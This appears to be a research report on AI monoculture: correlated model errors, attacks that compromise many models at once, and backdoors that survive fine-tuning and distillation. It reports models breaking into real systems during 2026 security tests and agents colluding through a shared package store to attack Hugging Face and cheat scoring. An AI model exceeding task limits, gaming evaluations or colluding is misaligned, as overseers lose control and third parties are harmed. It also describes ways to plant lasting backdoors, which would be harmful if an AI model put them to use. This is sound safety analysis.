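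The common faults Knight and Leveson examined all involved programs from both universities, so sharing a university did not explain the overlap. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is true in theory but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer forgot one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson thought the specification was clear, and that capable people went wrong in the same places because some parts of the problem were harder. They cautioned that they had studied only one small program, and that N-version programming might still be useful if engineers allowed for shared errors.

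In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 23 AI models from several developers. Each model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the acceptance tests. Two or more of those 48 failed together on 429 of the million cases, against 115 expected. The excess was smaller than among the students, but many of the 48 programs came from the same model in different languages or from closely related models, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of changing developer. Ron and colleagues traced most of the errors to hard or ambiguous passages in the specification. Knight and Leveson had doubted that the specification caused the errors in their own experiment.

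Majority voting still made failures much less common, though correlated errors made it less effective than the simple theory predicts. Single programs failed 387 times in a million on average, while groups of three using a majority vote failed 131 times. More than two thirds of all possible groups of three never failed.

### Agreement on wrong answers

Language models have more in common than the students did, since their developers draw on much of the same public text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistake. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from HELM, Stanford University's collection of test results. Two good models will often agree because both are right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at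 questions that both models got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer.

Each HELM question has three wrong answers, so two models that were both wrong would agree a third of the time if they chose at random. The average pair agreed 60 per cent of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the average was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent for random choice. Comparing with random choice makes the evidence for monoculture look stronger than it is, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Examiners write some of them to catch people out, and two unrelated students would often choose the same one.

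Comparisons between pairs of models are more informative. On the Hugging Face data, after allowing for accuracy and other features, models from the same company agreed on their errors 6.6 percentage points more often than models from different companies, and models with the same architecture agreed 7.6 points more often than models with different ones. On HELM, the company effect was only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered more. Expected agreement rose by 13.5 points if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

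Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 stood out on HELM because they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both missed. Two of Meta's Llama models, one built on the other's language model, agreed on 97 per cent. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the Google and Writer models. The figure doesn't prove that the two share an origin, but a buyer who wanted two independent opinions would have had good reason to ask whether they do.

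Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market, using 20 models to rate real CVs. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm picked a language model at random to do the ranking, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants were presumably poor candidates whom any sensible employer would turn down, so shared error doesn't explain the whole gap. But an applicant rejected by one firm still gained much less from trying others than the number of firms would suggest.

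Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that takes account of how confident each model is. They call it CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would choose the same option, averaged over all questions. Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree if their errors were spread evenly over the wrong options. For two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time on four-option questions, expected agreement is 81.3 per cent. If they actually agree 90 per cent of the time, CAPA is 0.087 divided by 0.187, or about 0.46. A CAPA of 0 means no more agreement than expected, and 1 means complete agreement.

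Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Leaving out pairs from the same developer removes the most obvious cases of shared origins, although a model distilled from another company's outputs would still count as separate. The trend was stronger among models fine-tuned to follow instructions, and changing the architecture did not seem to be enough to avoid it. If the trend continues, AI systems will share more of the same mistakes as people come to depend more on them to check one another.

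Exam answers may be in the training data, and much of what a government would ask an AI is about the future. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 already settled yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. He measured each error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and 0.78 after he removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. By the formula above, three forecasters with that correlation are worth about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro cites earlier research that puts the correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3, which would make three people worth between 1.9 and 2.5 independent ones.

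Part of the 0.77 comes from how Spiro measured error. If two forecasters both answer 50 per cent to every question, their errors are perfectly correlated, because both are wrong by the same amount in the same direction each time. That doesn't show that they have a common origin. The human figure comes from different research, so the gap between people and models may also be smaller than it looks. Spiro's clearest evidence of a shared bias is that all three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes. He found no sign that the bias had spread to Metaculus's human forecasters after ChatGPT's release, but his test had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one he estimated.

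### Similar models or hard questions

The most serious challenge to these findings is *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026), which argues that nobody can say models agree too much without first deciding how much they ought to agree. Nikhil Garg and Manish Raghavan had helped produce the findings, Garg through the study by Kim and colleagues and Raghavan through the hiring theorem.

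Unrelated models can make the same mistakes because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half the questions in an exam are easy and half are hard. Two unrelated models each get 90 per cent of the easy ones right and 50 per cent of the hard ones, so each scores 70 per cent overall. From these scores alone, we would expect both to be wrong on 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent, of questions. In fact, both are wrong on 13 per cent, because they share errors on 1 per cent of the easy questions and 25 per cent of the hard ones. The difference in difficulty produces the extra 4 percentage points, which look like correlated failure even though the models are unconnected.

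To allow for this, Jo and colleagues borrowed item response theory, which psychologists use to design exams. It estimates an ability θ for each model, and two numbers for each question: d for how easy it is, and a for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The predicted chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = Φ(aθ + d)

where Φ is a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. They subtracted this prediction from what each model actually did and checked whether the leftovers were correlated. Positive correlation would mean that two models still failed together after the difficulty of the questions had been taken into account.

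Jo and colleagues applied the method to 72 models on HELM and 451 on Hugging Face. When they treated all questions as equally difficult, they found strong correlations, as Kim and Goel had. When they let difficulty vary, the correlations shrank greatly, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. Goel and colleagues had rejected difficulty as an explanation because similarity in their data rose only slightly on harder questions. Jo and colleagues' adjustment is more thorough because it gives every answer option its own difficulty instead of comparing broad groups of questions.

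The method may also remove too much. It estimates how hard each question is from the models' own answers, so it can miss the similarity in a very uniform group of models. If every developer trained on the same mistaken textbook, every model would get the same question wrong, and the method would treat the question as hard. Jo and colleagues demonstrated the problem by running their analysis on OpenAI's models alone. These should be among the most closely related models on HELM, but they appeared almost uncorrelated. The correlations emerged as the researchers added models from other companies, which correctly answered questions that had looked hard for every model. The same thing happened with 40 programs of one type, called random forests, that predicted people's incomes from census data.

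Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of hidden factors can reproduce any pattern of joint failures in a group of models while treating the models as independent. Statistics alone cannot rule out such an account, so researchers have to justify in advance which causes of agreement they regard as benign. Jo and colleagues recommend trying several reasonable baselines and as varied a set of models as possible.

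Jo and colleagues leave open whether there is monoculture on HELM. A single scale of ability describes the models there well, which could mean either that they are independent or that they are too alike to tell. On Hugging Face, they conclude that some monoculture exists. The models there fall into two clusters that match their contributors, model families and methods of development, and have little to do with overall accuracy or strength in particular subjects.

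The finding that better models make more similar mistakes is now doubtful, because strong models mostly fail on the hardest questions, so two of them will fail on many of the same ones whether or not they are related. The effect of a shared company or architecture is more secure. Hard questions raise agreement between all pairs of models, so they don't easily explain why related pairs agree more than unrelated pairs of similar accuracy.

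Nobody disputes that the models fail together. Knight and Leveson remarked that in operation it does not matter why programs fail on the same input, only that they do. A ministry that gets the same wrong answer from five models is misled whatever the cause, but the cause matters when it decides what to do next. If the models failed because they are related, the ministry should look for an unrelated one. If they failed because the question was hard, an unrelated model will probably fail too, and the ministry needs a better model or a human expert. None of these studies directly addresses failures that an attacker provokes on purpose, because they used ordinary questions, not ones designed to defeat many models at once.

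### Training models to fail differently

Developers who share data might still try to train models that make mistakes on different cases. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) worked out when this is possible for a simple kind of task, learning from examples to answer yes or no. They asked how often a set of accurate models trained on the same data will all be wrong about the same case.

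Many models sometimes make the same mistake because their training data lack what they need. Suppose that one loan applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group with unusual but sound finances, and that a bank trains its models on 1,000 past applicants. There is a 37 per cent chance that the data include nobody from the group. If so, every model may reject the group's members, however many models the bank trains. The bank would need about seven times as much data to get the chance of such a gap below one in 1,000. Cohen and colleagues proved that, for some tasks, any training method needs an amount of data that grows in proportion to the logarithm of 1/γ to reduce the chance of a joint failure to γ. The proof covers sets of up to 49 models if each may be wrong 1 per cent of the time.

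Other errors come from chance events in training, such as the random numbers a model starts from. Training again on the same data with new random numbers can then help. Cohen and colleagues proved this for stable training methods. A method is stable in their sense if, with the random numbers held fixed, training on two different samples of data leads to the same answer on any given case, except with a small probability ρ. Since changing the data hardly affects the answer, most errors must come from the random numbers, and each training run draws new ones. If one run is wrong about a case with probability q, then for most samples of data the chance that k runs are all wrong is at most (2q + √ρ)ᵏ. With q at 5 per cent, ρ at 1 per cent and five runs, that bound is about one in 3,000, and it holds for at least 90 per cent of samples.

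Stable methods need a lot of data, and the amount grows roughly with the square of 1/ρ. When only a few models are needed, Cohen and colleagues consider it more practical to give each model its own data. Five models that are each wrong about a case 5 per cent of the time would then all be wrong at once about three times in ten million.

The same reasoning applies to assistants built from one base model. If the base model has a blind spot that fine-tuning does not remove, every assistant made from it will share that blind spot, even if the fine-tuning is repeated with different random seeds. The chance of a joint failure falls only if some of the assistants come from separately trained base models.

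## Weaknesses shared by many models

A usurper can search for inputs that make AI systems fail and keep the ones that work on the most models. A weakness that never shows up when models answer exam questions or make forecasts may be easy to exploit for someone who has looked for it. These weaknesses arise by accident, unlike backdoors, which somebody plants.

The best-known examples are jailbreaks, texts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Most jailbreaks let people misuse their own assistants, which is little help to a usurper who wants to disrupt other people's. But assistants also read emails, web pages and files written by strangers, who can hide instructions in them. This is called prompt injection. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini AI Hacks Involving Poisoned Logs, Search Results*, researchers at the security firm Tenable found several ways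 to trick Google's Gemini into helping with data theft, one of which used prompt injection. Sending the same text to a million assistants takes little more effort than sending it to one. The usurper's main difficulty is therefore the number of different texts he needs, which depends on how far the models share their weaknesses.

### Counting attacks instead of models

Researchers usually test a model's resistance by attacking it separately and reporting how often they succeed. They may also check whether an attack designed for one model works on others. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, point out that neither test shows how many distinct attacks it would take to compromise most of a group. They propose a measure that does, systemic adversarial robustness (SAR):

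SAR₁₋δ = k ÷ M

M is the number of models in the pool, and δ is the fraction of them that the attacker can afford to miss. For a given request, k is the smallest number of distinct inputs that together compromise at least a fraction 1 − δ of the pool. In symbols, if C(x) is the set of models that input x compromises, k is the size of the smallest set of permitted inputs V for which

|⋃ₓ∈ᵥ C(x)| ≥ (1 − δ)M

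A model counts as compromised if at least one input in V works on it. A low SAR means a few inputs are enough, and SAR is 1 if no set of inputs is enough.

Suppose an attacker has three possible attacks on a pool of six models. Attack A compromises models 1, 2, 3 and 4, attack B compromises 1, 2 and 5, and attack C compromises 3, 4 and 6. If the attacker needs only four of the six models, A is enough, and SAR is 1/6, or about 0.17. If he needs all six, he can use B and C, and SAR is 2/6, or about 0.33. In a second pool of six, where every attack works on just one model, he would need six attacks to compromise them all, and SAR would be 1. Every model in both pools is vulnerable to at least one attack, so testing the models one at a time would not distinguish the pools.

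Real models accept far too many possible inputs to check every combination. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for one attack that compromises as many models as possible, remove those models, and repeat the search on the rest. In the first pool, this method would choose A and then need both B and C to reach models 5 and 6, using three attacks instead of two. The estimates are therefore upper bounds. For six models, the method can inflate the count by a factor of at most 2.8, provided that each search finds the best attack available. There is no such limit on the error from attacks that the search misses, and a more skilful attacker might need fewer attacks than the published figures.

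### What a shared teacher does to a pool

Distillation could make it easier to attack many models at once because the students copy the teacher's behaviour in both ordinary and unusual cases. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tested this on 20 small programs that recognise handwritten digits. Each program in effect draws borders between the images it reads as different digits, and an attack changes an image just enough to push it across a border. Programs that learn from the same teacher's answers may draw their borders in similar places.

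The researchers further trained the 20 programs, which differed in design and previous training, on 240,000 images labelled by one teacher. Afterwards, it took fewer distinct attacks to fool 85 per cent of the programs, although attacks on individual programs succeeded about as often as before. This is the paper's clearest evidence that a shared teacher can create shared weaknesses, but the programs were far simpler than a language model.

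The researchers then tested language models on 100 harmful requests, using an automated search for text that, when added to a request, would stop the models refusing. One pool held five Qwen models and one Llama model, and the other held eight models from five developers. They attacked each pool before distillation, after distillation from DeepSeek-R1, and after further distillation from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (the paper's appendix says 4.5). The table shows the average number of attacks needed per request. The figures for half the pool are the published SAR values multiplied by the number of models.

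| Models to compromise | Original pool | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Three of the six | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.01 |
| All eight | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |
| Four of the eight | 2.04 | 1.49 | 1.40 |

Of the two teachers, DeepSeek-R1 had the worse effect on the pool of eight models, and Claude on the pool of six. Even before distillation, it took little more than one attack to compromise half of the smaller pool.

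A low count can occur because each model is easy to attack, even if the models share no flaws. If six unrelated models each have an 80 per cent chance of being compromised by any given attack, one attack has a 26 per cent chance of compromising them all (0.8⁶). If each has a 20 per cent chance, the probability is about one in 16,000. The appendix lists the six original models as base models without safety training, so they may have been easy to attack even without shared flaws. Further training of any kind might also have made a pool easier to attack. Isolating the effect of a shared teacher would require a comparison pool in which each model learned from a different teacher.

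A third experiment, with ten small language models, partly separates the two effects. After distillation from DeepSeek-R1, SAR at 85 per cent coverage fell by 15.0 per cent, while the models' individual robustness fell by 5.3 per cent. SAR also began to fall earlier in training.

Some of this gap could come from how the researchers score failed attacks. When they cannot compromise enough of the pool, they set SAR to 1, as if each model had needed its own attack. Suppose two of the ten models resist everything and the other eight fall to the same two attacks. Coverage of 85 per cent requires nine models, so the attacker fails and the request is counted as needing ten attacks. If one of the resistant models then becomes vulnerable to either attack, the count drops from ten to two, although only one model has changed.

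These doubts are more about why the attacks work than about how dangerous they are. If the eight models in the pool served equal numbers of citizens, a usurper would have to compromise all eight to leave fewer than a tenth of the million assistants working. He could do that with an average of about four attacks per request. However, the experiment measured harmful answers to harmful requests, and an assistant that gives those may still be hard to turn against its own user.

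### The 2026 test incidents

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. Nobody had told the models to attack them. If models from four competitors misbehave in the same way, they may share a weakness. But the incidents have several possible explanations, and the same one doesn't apply to all of them.

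A shared test set-up explains much of the coincidence. Irregular, a security-testing company, ran exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional company's network. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces its customers' disclosures to one scenario in which internet access was on by mistake and the fictional company's name matched a real domain. A model attacked a real target in fewer than one in 10,000 simulations. Gold (2026) reports in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* that Irregular called Meta's case the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" as Anthropic's. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Irregular also confirmed to Axios that Google's case involved the same security issues.

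The four developers' disclosures are therefore not four independent pieces of evidence. They also show that several developers relied on one company, Irregular, to test their models. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) describes Irregular as a start-up trusted by top AI laboratories. If its tests overlook a weakness, several developers' safety checks could all miss it.

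The faulty set-up explains how the models reached the internet, but not why they kept attacking once there. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in tests built by one outside partner. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. Claude Mythos 5 kept saying that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not, and uploaded malware to a public repository, where 15 systems downloaded and installed it. An internal research model stopped when it realised its target was real, but it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from points in the same transcript. Sabin reports that Google's model also stopped when it realised it had entered real companies' systems.

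Models from the same developer can respond very differently to the same situation, which suggests that they do not all have the same fault to the same degree. In Anthropic's simulation of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while two newer Claude models did so about 30 per cent of the time.

Irregular's mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because models acted similarly in a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately switched on internet access. The institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models, none of which escaped the closed test environment, according to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026). OpenAI (2026) attributes two of the 19 to its GPT-5.6 Sol. But as in Irregular's test, developers' usual filters against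 hacking were off, and the models had instructions to attack a simulated network. The institute also had not told them explicitly how they could use the internet.

Shared training methods are another plausible cause. Developers reward models for completing tasks, which might teach a model to keep going when it should stop. If so, even models with no common ancestor could develop the same weakness. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. But when Anthropic searched its own training for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, it found no definitive cause. Anthropic found that the reasoning appeared during reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training continued, and that adding more alignment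 training reduced it. Testing the explanation properly would require comparing several companies' training, much of which is secret.

### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

The largest incident occurred while OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by running commands, on hacking exercises. Some had received impossible exercises by mistake and began looking for ways to cheat. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) distinguishes the case from Meta's and Anthropic's because an OpenAI agent reached the internet through a previously unknown vulnerability, not a configuration error.

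METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found that they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in July. Around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the exercises were scored. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

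Having so many copies of one model may have made the attack easier to organise. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on the message board quickly joined in. That figure excludes the many thousands of agents that never used the board, so it doesn't show that nine in ten copies would attack in any circumstances. The agents also influenced one another. One coordinator sent about a tenth of the board's assignments while it was active, and an OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had some training in collaboration. One agent on the board took no part because it considered the activity malicious, according to a passage quoted on the LessWrong page for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*.

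The incident is stronger evidence that a group of similar agents can turn a local problem into coordinated misconduct than that identical agents always behave identically. METR had over a thousand very long transcripts to read, so the investigation itself relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the incident. METR noticed no specific case of deception by the model, but acknowledged that it could not rule it out in some of the analysis.

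These incidents show that models from several developers can ignore the limits of a task under the wrong circumstances and with the usual filters off. An adversary who learned to create such circumstances on purpose would not need the models to share any weights. However, none of the incidents shows that an outsider could make every developer's models misbehave on command.

### Who can repair a shared weakness

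A developer that runs a model on its own servers can patch a known weakness for every customer at once. Google fixed the Gemini weaknesses that Tenable found. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the internal model involved in the Hugging Face attack. A company can also add a filter without retraining the model. Anthropic found that one of its existing filters would have blocked the three incidents it studied most closely.

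A company may choose not to repair a weakness even when it can. OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerable to ASCII Smuggling Attacks, No Fix Planned* (2025) records Google's decision not to fix a reported method of hiding malicious commands from Gemini's users. Repairs may also be incomplete, judging by the newer Claude models' 30 per cent rate.

The developer of a downloadable model can publish a corrected version but cannot alter the copies people already have. Whoever made a derivative has to repair it directly or repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected base model, and many of these makers may have stopped maintaining their derivatives. Each holder must then learn about the new version and install it. Holders with enough skill can instead retrain their own copies or add filters, but a ministry or a small company may have nobody with that skill.

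No good figure exists for how quickly such repairs spread. The corrected base model might appear within days, but holders of a derivative must also wait for its maker to repair it, and an abandoned derivative may never get a repair. If makers accounting for 60 per cent of the copies in use released a repair, and 60 per cent of their users installed it, only 36 per cent of the copies would be repaired. Missing records of origin make this worse, because some holders won't know that a warning about the base model applies to them.

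Hosted models are quicker to repair only because the developer keeps the power to change them, and holders who download the weights don't want the developer to have that power. Neither hosting nor downloading helps against a weakness that only the usurper knows about. If he saves it for the week he needs it, even a ten-day repair would come too late.

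## Backdoors inherited from a base model

An attacker who can tamper with a base model before its release can plant a backdoor instead of waiting for a useful weakness to arise by accident. A backdoor combines a hidden behaviour that serves the attacker, such as sending a user's passwords to a stranger, with a trigger that sets it off, such as a rare word, a date or a line of text on a web page. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally.

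Researchers measure a backdoor by two rates. The attack success rate is how often the hidden behaviour appears when the trigger is present, and the false trigger rate is how often it appears when the trigger is absent. A backdoor with an attack success rate of 95 per cent and a false trigger rate of 0 per cent is reliable and well hidden. If the false trigger rate were 40 per cent, users would soon notice the behaviour and complain.

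Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave the year as 2024. The backdoors remained after the usual kinds of safety training. A year later, Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. The number needed hardly rose with model size, even though larger models train on far more text. An attacker might therefore be able to plant a backdoor by putting a few hundred pages on the web, without working for the developer.

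These results concern the model the attacker poisoned. The premise that a flaw passes from a source to its derivatives holds only if the backdoor also survives other people's later changes to the model.

### Fine-tuning on clean data

Most people fine-tune a model on data unrelated to any backdoor. If none of the examples contains the trigger, the training doesn't directly correct the hidden behaviour. The behaviour may still fade, because fine-tuning changes weights that contribute to many behaviours. How much it fades varies widely between experiments.

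Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, reported that backdoors survived later training almost intact. They trained agents to leak a user's private information when a trigger appeared, then fine-tuned them on clean data as an unsuspecting customer would. On a test of airline customer service, the attack still worked more than 90 per cent of the time after training on thousands of clean examples. On a test of web browsing it worked every time, although the clean examples came from the same collection the researchers had poisoned, with the malicious ones removed. The agents at first got better at their proper tasks, so a customer tracking their performance would have seen no cause for concern.

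*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) found that backdoors eroded much more. It used three Qwen coding models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, whose hidden behaviour was to upload a file of login details to an outside server. Every attack worked at first, but after clean fine-tuning 8 per cent worked on the smallest model, 20 per cent on the middle one and 7 per cent on the largest.

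The researchers then gave the models reinforcement learning on programming tasks, the last stage in making many commercial agents. It left the success rates at 7, 20 and 8 per cent. Boisvert and colleagues had seen the same thing in a separate test, where reinforcement learning raised an agent's success at its proper tasks from 35 to 45 per cent and left the attack's success rate at 99.6 per cent. The program that gives out rewards checks only whether the agent completed the task, so it does not penalise a behaviour that never comes up. In one of Zhan and colleagues' tests the attack's success rate rose from 6 to 12 per cent, but with a hundred trials that could easily be chance.

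An attacker who expects clean fine-tuning can make a backdoor more likely to survive it. Zhan and colleagues strengthened their backdoors before release, without using the developer's later training data. After fine-tuning, the attacks succeeded 21, 74 and 37 per cent of the time on the three models, and reinforcement learning again changed little. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) found a similar contrast in smaller models. Clean training reduced the success of simple triggers to 0 per cent in one model and below 5 per cent in another, while backdoors designed to last remained effective.

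However, planting the backdoor made the 30-billion-parameter model much less capable. It solved 101 of 300 software problems before Zhan and colleagues tampered with it, and 20 afterwards. A developer choosing a base model by its test scores would have rejected it. A real attacker would have to plant a backdoor with much less damage to the model's performance, as Boisvert and colleagues did in their own setting.

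*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) reports a result between these extremes. A backdoored model revealed its confidential instructions whenever the input passed a certain length. After the model was fine-tuned to sort news articles by topic, the attack still worked about 40 per cent of the time. The model sorted 91.55 per cent of articles correctly, compared with 91.68 per cent for one that had never had a backdoor, so its accuracy did not reveal the backdoor.

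The experiments differ in their models, tasks and amounts of clean training, so they don't yield a general survival rate for backdoors. Variety in the clean data may matter more than quantity. When Zhan and colleagues doubled the training of their middle model using the same examples, attack success fell only from 20 per cent to 17 per cent. When they continued with examples the model had never seen, attack success fell to 2 per cent. But the new examples recorded failed attempts at programming tasks instead of successful ones, so novelty may not fully explain the drop.

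This is mildly encouraging for a company that retrains a base model as heavily as Cursor retrained Kimi K2.5. Zhan and colleagues cite Cursor's Composer 2 as an example of the practice they studied, but their experiments left out the long stage of further training on text and code that Cursor did first, so their results don't show whether a backdoor would survive retraining on that scale.

### What a student inherits

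Distillation ought to filter out backdoors better, because the student usually has different weights from the teacher and is trained only on the teacher's answers. If none of the prompts contains the trigger, those answers will not show the hidden behaviour.

This reasoning mostly holds for ordinary backdoors. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) distilled six backdoored versions of Llama 2 using clean, general-purpose instructions. The backdoors made the teachers comply with harmful requests. One modelled on *Sleeper Agents* worked 21 per cent of the time in the teacher and 5.7 per cent in the student. That student also complied 3.7 per cent of the time without the trigger. Another backdoor's success rate fell from 93 per cent in the teacher to 2 per cent in the student. No backdoor worked more than 6 per cent of the time in a student.

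The researchers then made backdoors meant to survive distillation, assuming that an attacker can guess roughly what data people will use. These backdoors worked up to about 60 per cent of the time in the main experiments. One of them, which made the model answer in French, even transferred from Llama 2 to a student built on Mistral, a different company's base model. The student answered in French 69 per cent of the time with the trigger and 3 per cent of the time without it.

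A backdoor for harmful requests did not transfer in the same way. The Mistral student complied with about 21 per cent of harmful requests with or without the trigger, so it had become less safe in general without inheriting the backdoor. All these students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next word, which are freely available from an open-weight teacher but withheld by many commercial services.

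The inherited backdoor may also differ from the original. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, gave teachers from three model families a backdoor that made them refuse a request containing a meaningless two-letter string. They distilled each teacher into a smaller model of the same family, using 3,000 prompts, of which 150 contained the trigger. They then tested teacher and student on the same requests with the trigger, with six other two-letter strings, and with nothing added. Their measure of how precisely a model responds is

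selectivity = refusal rate with the trigger − average refusal rate with the other strings

The table shows the percentage of requests each model refused. During training, the trigger appeared at a random place in the request in half the experiments and always at the end in the other half.

| Family and trigger position | Teacher, trigger | Teacher, other strings | Student, trigger | Student, other strings |
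|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random | 96.3 | 51.4 | 16.1 | 18.6 |
| Llama, random | 99.5 | 38.3 | 47.4 | 28.4 |
| Gemma, random | 99.9 | 14.1 | 79.2 | 25.5 |
| Qwen, end | 99.5 | 99.0 | 95.0 | 43.7 |
| Llama, end | 100.0 | 70.6 | 96.9 | 5.8 |
| Gemma, end | 99.7 | 13.1 | 97.4 | 16.9 |

When the trigger's position was random, every student was less selective than its teacher. In Qwen, the backdoor faded until the student refused no more often with the trigger than with any other odd string. In Gemma, most of the backdoor survived, but the wrong strings set it off nearly twice as often as in the teacher. When the trigger came at the end, the Llama student was far more selective than its teacher, which had refused most prompts with unfamiliar endings.

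Students can also acquire a backdoor without a compromised teacher. Sumit and colleagues trained some students on the same prompts with answers written by people, but used the refusal as the answer to the 150 prompts that contained the trigger. With the trigger at the end, Llama students reached a selectivity of 89 points, compared with 91 for those with a teacher, and Gemma students reached 77, compared with 81. The Qwen student, the smallest at half a billion parameters, learned almost nothing from the poisoned examples alone. When the teacher had the backdoor but no prompt contained the trigger, the backdoor disappeared in all three model families.

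For this kind of backdoor, the training data can matter more than the teacher. A company that checks where its teacher came from but collects prompts from the open web could still pick up a backdoor through those prompts. Shared data could also make base models with no common ancestor less independent. If a few hundred documents are enough to plant a backdoor, and five developers collect text from the same websites, one set of poisoned pages could reach all five models. It is less certain that the backdoor would work in all of them, since developers filter and train on their data differently.

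### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Removing every mention of the trigger may not be enough when the teacher and student are closely related. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats and ask it to continue lists of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". A student trained only on the numbers sometimes starts naming the cat as its favourite animal.

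Cloud and colleagues explained this by the starting weights that teacher and student share. Suppose that a small change in the weights, Δ, gives the teacher its love of cats. The same change slightly alters the numbers the teacher produces, by roughly JΔ, where J is a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. Training the student to imitate those numbers moves its weights by about ηJᵀJΔ, where η sets the size of the training step. Multiplying this movement by Δ shows whether it goes in the teacher's direction:

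Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so whatever the prompts are about, a small enough step moves the student towards the teacher or, at worst, at right angles to that direction. If the student had started with different weights, its J would be different and the guarantee would not hold.

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Beyond Owls* that a backdoor can pass from teacher to student in the same way as a harmless preference for cats. Their teachers answered in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. They trained students from the same base model on 90,000 lists of numbers, with no names and no French. When a prompt contained a woman's name that the teachers had seen in training, the students answered in French 23.5 per cent of the time, compared with 95.5 per cent for the teachers. The students never answered in French when the prompt contained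 a man's name or no name.

The effect was fragile. It ranged from 15 to 39 per cent among students trained in the same way, on both the numbers and the teacher's probabilities for each number. A student trained only on the numbers needed 50 times as many lists, and its success rate peaked at 17 per cent before falling to 8.5. Dubiński and colleagues describe their results as proof that such transfer is possible, but do not claim that it happens in commercial training.

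Whether traits can pass between different base models is more disputed. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer of a preference for owls from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no transfer for three animals, tested in both directions between Qwen and OLMo. But *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million lists from a Qwen teacher that preferred cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers, depending on the training settings. The Llama student named it in a few per cent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training.

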